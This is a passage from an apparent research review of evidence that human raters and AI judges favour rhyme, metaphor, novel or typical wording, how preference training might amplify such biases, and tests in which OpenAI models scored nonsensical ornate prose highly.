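Some of the cleanest evidence concerns rhyme, which is not figurative but is easy to remove from a sentence. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected 30 obscure rhyming sayings such as "Woes unite foes." They replaced one rhyming word with a synonym to make altered versions such as "Woes unite enemies" and "Misfortunes unite foes." Twenty students confirmed that they didn't know the sayings and that the versions meant the same thing. Sixty others each read ten rhyming sayings and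 twenty altered ones, and rated on nine-point scales how easy each was to understand and how accurately it described human behavior.

The rhyming sayings averaged 6.38 for accuracy, and the two altered versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. Ratings for ease of understanding were almost the same (7.06, 6.83 and 7.11). When the researchers asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate than others, all 60 students answered no.

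These are close to minimal pairs, but "Great spenders are bad loaners" and "Fear encourages sharp listening" are awkward as well as unrhymed, and awkwardness alone might lower a rating.

The same researchers found in a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), that the advantage of rhyme shrank when they cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. So raters can apparently correct for some of the effect when told to.

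McGlone and Tofighbakhsh propose that rhyme makes a sentence easier to process and that readers mistake this ease for conviction. *Rhyme as reason* (Blohm, Dera and Willems, 2023) tested this by tracking the eye movements of 54 people as they read 48 Dutch couplets with or without their rhymes. Readers rated the rhyming versions as more meaningful. Rhyme did not speed up reading in general, but differences in reading time on the rhyming words accounted for part of the effect on meaningfulness, so ease seems to be one cause among several.

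Other stylistic devices have had much smaller effects. Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and Sharpinskyi (2020) studied antimetabole, a figure that repeats words in reverse order, as in "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get." Their four experiments, with 797 people in all, compared such statements with versions that used synonyms to break the pattern. The original statements seemed more accurate in three of the four experiments, but the differences ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

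Concrete wording has a similarly small effect. In *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated an earlier experiment in which trivia statements seemed truer when they were worded concretely. In their two large replications, the average difference was 0.08 and 0.11 of its standard deviation across participants, smaller than in the original experiment.

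Even effects this small could matter in training. Suppose two answers differ in perceived accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, the largest gap for antimetabole, and a rater judges each with independent, normally distributed error of one standard deviation. The rater would choose the more stylish answer about 52.5% of the time. Under the assumptions of the first section's worked example, with β at 0.1, that preference would raise a style's share of answers from 5% to about 12%.

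Familiarity has a larger effect than any of these except perhaps rhyme. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which statements people had encountered before seemed truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh mention an earlier finding that American students judged "Opposites attract" to be more accurate than a long literal sentence making the same claim. A stock figure of speech may therefore seem more credible because it is well known, so a rater judging accuracy may favor the desk comparison even if the houseguest comparison is more enjoyable.

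### Metaphor and persuasion

Persuasion experiments on metaphor typically give one group a message containing a metaphor and another group a literal version, then compare how far each group accepts the message's position. In *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor a Meta-Analysis* (2002), Sopory and Dillard combined the early experiments and found a correlation of 0.07 between metaphorical wording and attitude change, which accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in attitudes. A later meta-analysis, covering studies from 2001 to 2015, found a correlation of 0.09.

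The effect was much larger, at 0.42, when a message used a single novel metaphor near the beginning, did not extend it, and applied it to a familiar subject. This estimate is probably too high, because the review tested seven such conditions and some will look favorable by chance. "Every tab is a houseguest who never quite leaves the kitchen" would meet the conditions for the larger effect as the opening line of an answer to someone who uses a browser every day. The desk comparison would not, because it is well worn and the answer extends it to sheets of paper and a filing cabinet.

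A rater who marks an assistant's answer as helpful is judging something closer to the author's competence than to attitude change, though. The two can differ, because a reader can accept an argument without thinking well of its author. Sopory and Dillard found that metaphor had no effect on the author's perceived competence (a correlation of −0.01). It also didn't improve the author's perceived character (−0.02), and it made the author seem only slightly more dynamic (0.06). These results count against the idea that metaphor generally makes a writer look more knowledgeable.

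The largest of these reviews, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019), covers political messages and combines 91 studies with 34,783 participants. It separates metaphorical words, such as describing the euro crisis as "under fire," from metaphorical concepts, such as reporting an election as a contest of strategy without necessarily using any figurative words. Metaphorical messages differed from other messages by 0.22 standard deviations for concepts and only 0.04 for words. The result for words is the relevant one for a preference for figurative wording.

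That small average combines different effects on attitudes and beliefs. Metaphorical words moved attitudes, such as support for a policy, by 0.03 standard deviations, and beliefs, such as who is to blame for a problem, by 0.27. The estimate for beliefs comes from 16 studies and is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.48. But it is more worrying, because a rater who checks an answer's accuracy is deciding what to believe.

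Publication bias may have inflated the average effects. Across both kinds of metaphor, the average effect was 0.13 in journal studies and 0.05 in studies published elsewhere, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects. However, one standard correction for missing studies left the overall average unchanged at 0.11.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

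The best-known experiments in this field concern the conclusions people draw from a metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, but both groups saw the same crime statistics. When asked for solutions, 74% of the students who read about a beast emphasized enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Most of the others suggested social reform.

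In later experiments in the same paper, changing a single word in the first sentence, "beast" or "virus," was enough to produce a difference, but having people think of a synonym for one of those words before reading a paragraph without the metaphor was not. The metaphor also affected which information people wanted to look up next when it opened the report, but had no detectable effect when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what follows. If so, a metaphor in an assistant's first sentence could affect how a rater reads the rest of the answer.

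*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) found a similar effect when people chose from a list of policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers repeated that experiment in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), adding a literal version, "Crime is a problem," and versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened," which might reinforce either metaphor. Two of their four experiments also measured participants' opinions before they read the text. The samples were 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people, first in the Netherlands and then in the United States.

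None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, the average preference for enforcement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.05 after "beast," 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after the literal "problem." Reading the text did change opinions, but in the same direction whichever word it used. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Without a literal version and a measurement before reading, an experimenter could mistake the effect of the text's subject for that of the metaphor.

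Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), reclassifies one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated them 59 in 2011, but a new group rated them 37 in 2014. Counting them as reform reversed the result, as this table of first choices shows. The first two rows come from open-ended answers.

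| Experiment | People counted | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, several metaphorical words | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues' largest, original text, old coding | 350 | 52% | 58% |
| The same data pooled with a new experiment, new coding | 876 | 34% | 30% |
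| New experiment with two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

A result that reverses when one policy changes category is weak evidence for either side. The experiment in the last row is better because it left out the disputed policy and offered only street patrols or education reform. It found a statistically significant difference of about eight percentage points (p = 0.039), less than half the original gap.

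The reply also objects to using "problem" as a neutral control, because the word differs from "beast" and "virus" in vividness and emotional force as well as in being literal.

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and reported a successful replication. However, the result depended on a one-tailed test and on leaving out answers that gave equal weight to both approaches, and it was not significant under the original analysis. Together, these experiments suggest that the choice of metaphor can influence which solution people prefer, but probably by much less than the first paper reported.

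They also compared one metaphor with another and measured support for enforcement, without asking participants which report was better. In the first experiment, only 3% of participants named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most of the others pointed to the statistics. In the later data, about 65% could remember which word they had read, but those who remembered were no more likely to give answers that matched it. Asking raters to explain their choices may therefore fail to reveal that a metaphor affected them.

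### Sentences that only sound deep

*On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) tested sentences that made no claim, whereas the experiments above embellished claims that readers could understand. The sentences came from websites that combine impressive words at random in grammatical order, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." About 280 university students rated the profundity of ten of these sentences on a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and roughly a quarter of the students gave an average rating of 3 or more.

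Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to pictures in *Bullshit Makes the Art Grow Profounder*, a set of four studies with 818 participants. People rated computer-generated abstract images as more profound when the images had randomly generated titles such as "The Deaf Echo" than when they had no title. Mundane titles such as "Canvas 8" did not have this effect. The randomly generated titles also made abstract works by human artists seem more profound.

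These studies suggest that a minority of raters might credit "A tab is a comma in the machine's long sleep" with depth. But participants in both studies were asked about profundity, which invites people to look for a hidden meaning, and neither an abstract painting nor a random aphorism has a practical purpose. A rater thinking about why a user's laptop is slow has a reason to notice that the line about the comma doesn't explain it. The risk of over-rewarding such lines is greater for requests with no clear test of success, such as advice about grief or a reflection on friendship.

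### What a good analogy earns

Sopory and Dillard compared six explanations for metaphor's persuasive effect and found that the evidence best supported superior organization, the idea that a metaphor helps readers connect and arrange a message's points. If that is right, metaphors persuade partly by helping readers understand the message, which raters ought to reward.

In *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, Donnelly and McDaniel (1993) taught students scientific ideas through either a literal explanation or an analogy, then gave them multiple-choice tests. Students who had read the analogy did better on questions that required an inference but worse on basic details.

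The effect also depends on the analogy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky cite Gentner and Gentner's *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (1983), which found that students who thought of electric current as flowing water did better on problems about combining batteries, while those who thought of it as a teeming crowd did better on problems about resistors. Each analogy made some relationships clear and left others obscure. Comparing computer memory to a desk has similar limits. It correctly suggests that more memory would help, as a bigger desk would, but it also wrongly suggests that rearranging browser tabs would free memory, as tidying a desk frees space.

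To test whether raters reward figurative language for aiding understanding or only for its appeal, an experiment would need at least three versions of the same explanation: a literal one, one with an apt analogy, and one with an equally vivid and pleasant image that explains nothing. Raters would compare each figurative version with the literal one under ordinary instructions. Different people would each read one version and answer questions about it, some requiring inference, immediately and again a week later. These comprehension tests are necessary because figurative wording may also make readers think they understood more than they did.

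Suppose raters chose the apt analogy over the literal version 60% of the time and the decorative image over the literal version 55% of the time, and only the analogy improved test scores. By the formula from the first section, the reward gaps would be about 0.41 and 0.20. If the two images were equally charming, about half of the analogy's reward would be for charm, and the rest could be for the understanding it produced. The hardest part would be matching the images for charm, which would require many explanations and independent ratings of how much readers liked each image apart from its context.

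The same researchers could also attach the images to wrong explanations, such as the claim that open tabs slow a laptop by filling up its screen. An analogy that helps raters understand such a claim should make the error easier to spot. If raters instead marked the wrong explanation as more accurate when it came with an image, the extra credit would be unearned. Repeating the test with McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's warning to separate style from content would show how much of this bias raters could correct for themselves.

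## What human raters choose between machine-written texts

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides data for a rough comparison of how novel wording influences lay raters and professional writers. Novel expressions predicted the experts' choices more strongly than the public's, the opposite of what we would expect if lay raters over-reward novelty by the standard of expert judgment. The two results are less comparable than they look. The study also shows in detail what experts mean when they call a phrase creative.

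### What professional writers call creative

Saakyan and colleagues had 26 professional writers closely read passages of fiction about 400 words long. The main study used fifty passages from stories in the *New Yorker* and fifty from OLMo and OLMo-2, two language models whose training data is public. For each machine-written passage, the researchers gave the model a one-sentence summary of a *New Yorker* passage and asked for a passage of similar length in the same author's style. Three writers read each passage.

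Software highlighted some of the expressions, and the writers answered three yes-or-no questions about each one: whether it made sense on its own, whether it fit the surrounding text, and whether it was novel, meaning unusual, surprising or original. An expression counted as creative only if a writer answered yes to all three. Writers could also highlight creative expressions that the software had missed. The study collected 8,618 judgments of 2,783 highlighted expressions, including those from a small extra batch of passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

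The question about fit is close to a question about aptness, but it covers any awkward or incoherent phrase, not just figures of speech. One writer faulted OLMo-2's "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" for mixing metaphors. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" also failed on fit. A simile comparing a fallen pine bough to a giant's severed hand passed all three tests.

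The researchers also measured statistical novelty by checking how often each word of an expression follows the words before it in the trillions of words used to train the OLMo models. An expression one standard deviation more novel by this measure had roughly twice the odds of being judged creative (an odds ratio of 1.96). Still, raters judged expressions in the most novel quarter not creative about 91% of the time.

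That percentage sounds worse than it is, because creative expressions were rare everywhere. The study's regression implies that a typical writer judging a *New Yorker* passage has about a 4% chance of finding an expression of average novelty creative, and a 7% chance for one a standard deviation above average. Statistical novelty therefore helps to find creative expressions, but most of what it flags isn't creative. It also misses many, since a quarter of the creative expressions were less novel than average. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers," which uses ordinary words in an ordinary order.

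The writers often disagreed about which phrases were creative. In the most novel quarter of expressions, 9% of individual judgments were "creative," and at least one writer called 21% of the expressions creative. With just under three judgments per expression, that share would have been about 23% if the writers had chosen independently. Part of this disagreement comes from the method, because when one writer highlighted an extra phrase, the analysis counted the others as not finding it creative. But one expert's judgment of one metaphor is clearly noisy, and only averages over many judgments are of much use.

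In the *New Yorker* passages, unusual expressions fitted as well as ordinary ones, but in the machine-written passages they fitted less often. For each standard deviation increase in statistical novelty, the odds that an expression fitted fell by about 38% in OLMo-2's passages and about 16% in those of the older, smaller OLMo. At average novelty, OLMo-2's expressions fitted more often than the *New Yorker*'s, so its difficulty was specific to unusual phrases. Rewarding novelty alone would push such a model toward the phrases least likely to fit.

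GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed a similar trend, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers had only five passages from each model and could not search the training data. The odds that an expression counted as creative were about half as high for these two models as for human writers, much like the odds for the OLMo models. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Experts and the crowd

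To test whether novelty affects people's choices, Saakyan and colleagues needed to score many more passages than the writers could read. They gave GPT-5 some of the writers' annotations as examples and had it list the novel expressions and the ill-fitting ones in each new passage.

They first checked GPT-5's lists against the writers' own marks using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of marked expressions a judge finds with the share of its picks that are right. A judge that found 41% of the marked expressions and was right in 41% of its picks would score 41. GPT-5 scored about 41 for novel expressions and about 13.5 for ill-fitting ones, while random picks scored 9.6 and 2.3. The writers disagreed with one another, so no judge could reach 100, but the low score for ill-fitting expressions is still a serious weakness. The other leading models they tested did about as well.

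The researchers then applied GPT-5's lists to two existing sets of choices. In the first, expert writers chose between an imitation of a famous author by a writer from a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) program and one by a language model. The second came from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The odds ratios below show how a text's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of the listed expressions per word than its rival.

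| | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Texts compared | MFA writer against model | Model against model |
| Number of comparisons | 450 | 450 |
| Odds ratio for novel expressions | 1.88 (p = 0.014) | 1.24 (p = 0.054) |
| Odds ratio for ill-fitting expressions | 0.95 (p = 0.83) | 0.77 (p = 0.020) |

Novel expressions had a small effect on lay raters' choices that fell just short of significance, while ill-fitting expressions counted against a text. These results complicate the claim that lay raters over-reward novelty, because raters easily impressed by unusual wording should have strongly favored novel expressions and barely penalized ill-fitting ones.

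But GPT-5's novelty score mostly reflects successful novelty. The instructions told it to pick only truly novel expressions, and the writers it was imitating seldom used "novel" for a phrase that didn't fit (about 5% of the time). If the crowd liked bad metaphors, that would have to show up in the other score, which is much less accurate. The ill-fitting expressions GPT-5 caught may have been mostly clumsy or incoherent. If so, it remains unclear whether the crowd also dislikes lines like "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs."

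The odds ratios also don't show that experts care more about novelty than the public does. Each ratio gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty, and the size of a standard deviation depends on the dataset. An MFA writer and a language model probably differ more in their use of novel expressions than two popular models do. If each extra novel expression per thousand words raised the log-odds of winning by 0.1 for both experts and the crowd, and the standard deviation were six expressions in the expert pairs and two in the crowd pairs, the odds ratios would be 1.82 and 1.22. That is almost exactly the reported gap, though both groups in this example have the same taste.

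The expert regression also allows for much more variation between raters and between sources of text than the crowd regression does, which inflates its coefficients relative to the crowd's. A standard approximation that removes this inflation lowers the experts' figure from 1.88 to about 1.5 and leaves the crowd's at about 1.2. Even without this correction, the two estimates are only about one and a half standard errors apart, so chance could explain the difference.

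Authorship may also explain the result. Anything that human writers do better than models, such as plot or dialogue, will tend to accompany novel expressions in the expert pairs, and the experts may have been choosing for those qualities. Stylistic bias in GPT-5 is a less likely explanation, because Creativity Index, an earlier measure that matches word sequences against a large body of text, also predicted the experts' choices (odds ratio 1.66).

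### The pull of the typical

Other evidence suggests that raters prefer familiar, predictable answers to novel ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Verbalized Sampling* and call the preference typicality bias. They attribute it partly to fluency and repeated exposure, which psychologists had already proposed as causes.

Their main test used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. For each answer, they computed the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under a base model, meaning one that has had no training on preferences. This is average surprisal with the sign reversed, so a higher value means more typical text. They then estimated α in the equation

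r = r_true + α × log-probability,

where r is the reward implied by raters' choices and r_true is the answer's real usefulness. If raters were indifferent to typicality, α would be zero. It came out at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both far from zero statistically. An answer that was more typical than its rival by one standard deviation had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score.

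A second analysis covered all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness. The estimates of α fell to 0.46 and 0.49, but the odds ratio per standard deviation rose from about 1.4 to 1.8 because the answers in the larger set differed more in typicality. The higher odds ratio therefore does not mean that the bias grew, and odds ratios from different sets of pairs are hard to compare for this reason.

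Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. One may be clearer, more complete or more grammatical, and a base model will usually assign a higher probability to grammatical text. The pairs also weren't matched for length. Later words are generally easier to predict than early ones, so longer answers tend to have higher average log-probabilities, and raters often like longer answers. Some of the 59% may therefore reflect length or polish.

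Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets, without controlling for correctness. The preferred answer was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so the figures for that dataset aren't evidence about human preferences.

If the bias is real, training will amplify it. Zhang and colleagues substitute their equation into the first section's formula for the optimum. Among equally useful answers, each answer's probability after training is proportional to its starting probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. With a power of 2, an image that the base model used ten times as often as another would become a hundred times as common as the other. The measured α does not give the power directly, because it applies to the average log-probability per token, while the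 formula uses the total for the whole answer. But the bias would still make likely answers more likely, and researchers call the resulting loss of variety mode collapse.

In the paper's opening example, a model receives the same request for a joke about coffee five times. Each time it replies, "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" The joke is whimsical and also the most typical answer available. When asked instead for five jokes with their probabilities, the model offers five different puns, so training had not erased the alternatives. Across creative writing tasks, this kind of prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

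*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained to imitate examples can end up either less varied than those examples (mode collapse) or more varied, depending on the model and the data.

Porter and Machery (2024) raised a similar question before these studies in the widely discussed *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They asked people without expertise in poetry to rate poems by well-known poets and ChatGPT's imitations of those poets. Participants rated the imitations higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggested that the imitations were easier to understand and that readers mistook the human poets' complexity for incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized ChatGPT's poems in a reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry Is Incompetent and Banal*.

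Both sides may be right, since readers can sincerely prefer a banal poem. A reward for the imitations would be accurate by the standard of the readers' ratings but far too high by Davis's. However, the experiment does not isolate figurative language, because the poems also differed in vocabulary, age, form and subject. Some of the human poets wrote centuries ago, and modern readers may struggle with their English even where it is literal.

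### Familiar figures

Raters can like both figurative language and typical text, because a stock metaphor is both figurative and typical. For example, a base model's training data probably contains many comparisons of computer memory to a desk, so using one makes an answer more figurative without making it very surprising.

Even an unusual metaphor changes the typicality of a long answer very little. Suppose that replacing the desk image with the houseguest who never quite leaves the kitchen lowers the total log-probability of a 200-token answer by 20, or 0.1 per token. With α at 0.57, the reward falls by 0.057, and a rater would choose the houseguest version about 49% of the time if the two answers were otherwise equally appealing. In a 20-token joke, the same substitution would lower the average log-probability by 1 per token, and the rater would choose the houseguest version about 36%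 of the time. If these figures carry over to individual phrases, which nobody has tested, typicality bias should affect one-line jokes strongly and metaphors in long explanations only slightly.

A slight penalty can still matter after training. Suppose that 95% of the starting model's answers are literal, 4% use the desk metaphor and 1% use the houseguest metaphor. Suppose also that the desk earns 0.20 more reward than a literal answer, as in the first section's example, and the houseguest earns 0.057 less than the desk. With β at 0.1, the desk rises to about 23% of answers and the houseguest to about 3%. Metaphors become five times as common, and the ratio of desks to houseguests grows from 4 to 1 to about 7 to 1. A preference for metaphors, combined with a weaker preference for familiar ones, could therefore lead an assistant to develop verbal tics, using many metaphors but few different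 ones.

The example assumes that raters like the desk at least as much as the houseguest. Giora and colleagues' students found novel metaphors, but not familiar ones, more pleasing than literal wording, though they weren't rating helpfulness. A study could help settle the matter by having raters compare four versions of the same explanation: plain literal, oddly worded literal, stock metaphor and fresh metaphor. If raters penalized unusual wording in the literal versions but not in the metaphors, figurative language would be an exception to typicality bias.

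### Words that models overuse

Individual words are easier to study than metaphors. Many words that people associate with AI writing are worn metaphors, such as "delve," which originally meant to dig. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tested whether raters' preferences could explain why models use such words so often.

The researchers first had two versions of a small Llama model continue the opening halves of nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. One was the base model, and the other had been trained further, including on preferences. The further-trained version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. It used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4.

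Juzek and Ward then had the trained model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. They removed versions containing "delve" or other notorious words, because raters might recognize these as signs of AI. For 30 abstracts, they paired a version rich in the remaining overused words with one of similar length that had few of them. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, from countries where English is official or widely used, because AI companies often hire raters in such places. They excluded nearly half the participants for carelessness, which left 4,039 choices.

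The raters chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time. Under the assumptions of the first section's example, with β at 0.1, this preference would multiply the odds of such wording by about 2.6. That is much less than the more than eightyfold increase for "nuanced," although repeated rounds of training or a lower β could increase the multiplier.

The evidence for even this small preference is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. The main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them and each pair of abstracts received about 135. A second analysis accounts for differences between people and between pairs. It also estimates 52.4%, but with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The very small p-value reported for that analysis appears to test whether the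 share differs from zero, rather than from 50%.

"Nuanced" also poses a problem for the theory. It had the largest increase of any word, yet raters chose the richer version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data, and they suggest that the word may have stood out. If so, raters may like this kind of vocabulary until they notice it, much as people stop liking repetition once it becomes obvious.

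The experiment also complicates the case for typicality bias. Its scoring favored words that the trained model uses much more often than the base model does, and a base model usually assigns such words low probability. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the raters therefore slightly preferred less typical vocabulary. Both findings could be true, because a few rare words hardly change the average probability of a hundred-word abstract. But that measure defines "typical" by the base model's training text, which is different from what a rater finds familiar or expects a good abstract to sound like.

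Juzek and Ward offer several explanations for the raters' choices, including age, dialect and the task. People who skim unfamiliar science may treat certain words as signs of quality. They could similarly take a metaphor in a technical explanation as a sign that the writer understands the subject well enough to simplify it.

### What large preference datasets record

Existing preference datasets contain far more choices than any experiment, so a strong taste for figurative language might be visible in them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to find out what raters favor in such data without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small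 neural network, to break each difference into a few recurring features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

The features found in the seven datasets include bulleted lists, refusals, slang and advice about sustainability. None of the features is figurative wording, such as metaphor or simile.

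The effect of humor on raters' choices varies with the setting. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. An informal tone helped considerably on LMArena, but in PRISM, where people discussed values and contentious topics with chatbots, it hurt more than any other feature the researchers compared across datasets. One developer could therefore get a more playful assistant than another by training on a different dataset, even if both reproduce their raters' choices perfectly.

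The Reddit feature, however, describes a joke or one-liner given instead of detailed guidance, which differs from a complete answer about tax with a playful aside at the end. The Tulu dataset has a more relevant feature, a serious tone without humor or playfulness, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 12 percentage points. But imaginative, descriptive prose also lowered that chance, by about 4 points, and a language model supplied most of Tulu's labels.

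*VibeCheck* (2024) found that Chatbot Arena users tended to prefer humorous answers when comparing Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was more humorous, but it also used more formatting and examples and commented less on ethics. All of these traits were associated with winning, so the apparent preference for humor may be due to the others. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) measures a combined "creativity/engagement" feature on the same site, so a high score could reflect an apt metaphor, a lively anecdote or neither.

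Some evaluations give points for figures of speech on the rating form itself. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) asked two people to rate 200 short texts, half of them by GPT-3.5, and then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score texts by six models. The three questions under originality include whether the sentence contains a simile, metaphor, antithesis or hyperbole, and whether it avoids clichés. If the three questions count equally, a sentence with a worn simile could score 5 out of 5 for containing a simile and 1 on each of the other two questions, an average of 2.3, while an equally unoriginal literal sentence would average 1.

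The models also had instructions to write "a literary text in one sentence" about a theme such as love or longing. A model that answers with a simile every time is roughly following these instructions, so its similes reveal little about what raters would choose in ordinary conversation. They do show how a rubric can reward any figure of speech, whether or not it fits.

None of these analyses isolates figurative language, so the large datasets neither confirm nor rule out a general preference for it. Movva and colleagues' method would probably miss such a preference, because it looks for at most 32 features per dataset and a single metaphor barely changes the embedding of a long answer. The preference is also undetectable unless one answer is more figurative than the other. In one of the seven datasets, Community Alignment, a single model wrote all the candidate answers in a fairly uniform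 style, so raters could rarely choose between a figurative answer and a literal one.

To compare preferences across datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model read 10,000 pairs of answers from each dataset and mark which answer in each pair showed a given feature more strongly. Researchers could run a more targeted search by using the same method for metaphors, similes and playful asides. Marking which of these fit would be harder, since GPT-5 did poorly at that task.

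## Tests of AI judges with ornate and nonsensical prose

GPT-5 was poor at spotting phrases that don't fit their surroundings. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested OpenAI's models for a more serious failure, giving high marks to gibberish.

OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 partly for its metaphors. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, compares a poem by GPT-5 with one by the older GPT-4o. It praises images such as "Kyoto's bell rolls evening down the hill" and calls the GPT-4o poem more conventional and too direct.

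### From a surveillance camera to whispering photons

According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Heilig started with a plain text about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations, adding words from categories such as references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10 and repeated the tests many times.

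The most extreme versions hardly made sense. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ended with "Photons whispering prayers". The models rated it highly, and they consistently scored nonsense above the simpler wording, even with reasoning features switched on to make them write out intermediate steps before answering.

The plain text is a weak baseline because its three flat sentences could fairly get a low mark for literary quality, so it is no error to score a version with some noir atmosphere higher. It is more surprising that the scores stayed high after the text stopped meaning anything. The Star does not give the individual scores, so it is unclear how much better the nonsense did, or whether it also beat a version that was ornate but made sense. The question may also have affected the scores, since asking about literary quality invites a judge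 to read the text as experimental poetry, while asking about an explanation of laptop memory would not.

Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them. The nonsense sometimes improved the evaluation and sometimes worsened it. This inconsistency makes the models unreliable judges, but it would not steadily push an assistant toward nonsense, because training only strengthens features that raise the reward on average. The evidence for a consistent bias therefore comes from the literary ratings, which are furthest from what most people ask an assistant to do.

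The tests covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the latest in March 2026. Heilig had published a similar experiment in August, and he later noticed GPT describing some of his phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this to mean that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and modified the chatbot to recognize the phrases. The newer models might instead have learned them from training data that included his posts or discussions of them. Either way, the old phrases are no longer a fair test, because a model that recognizes them may still reward new ones of the same kind. Anyone repeating the experiment should write new nonsense for each model.

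### Would people do any better?

Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, agreed that nonsense could "short circuit" a model's judgment. But he said that almost any form of intelligence will have blind spots, and that it was not clear to him that people are very different.

The students who saw depth in random aphorisms lend him some support, but they rated nonsense on its own rather than choosing between it and a plain text. We therefore can't tell from their ratings whether they would have made the same mistake as GPT-5.

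A fair comparison would give people and models the same texts, the same question and the same scale, without naming an author. It would also need more versions than a plain text and an ornate one. Heilig's most extreme sentences differ from his first text both in ornament and in making no sense, so a researcher should vary the two separately:

| | Makes sense | Makes no sense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The man saw a surveillance camera. | The camera rained the man. |
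| Ornate | The camera's red eye followed him through the rain. | Photons whispering prayers through a cryptographic hash. |

Shevlin would be right about this bias if both people and models rated the ornate nonsense above the plain sentence that makes sense, and wrong if only the models did. The plain nonsense matters because a judge might reward anything baffling, even in simple words. Editors and ordinary readers should take part as separate groups, since existing work on short stories suggests they would disagree.

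### Taking ornament away

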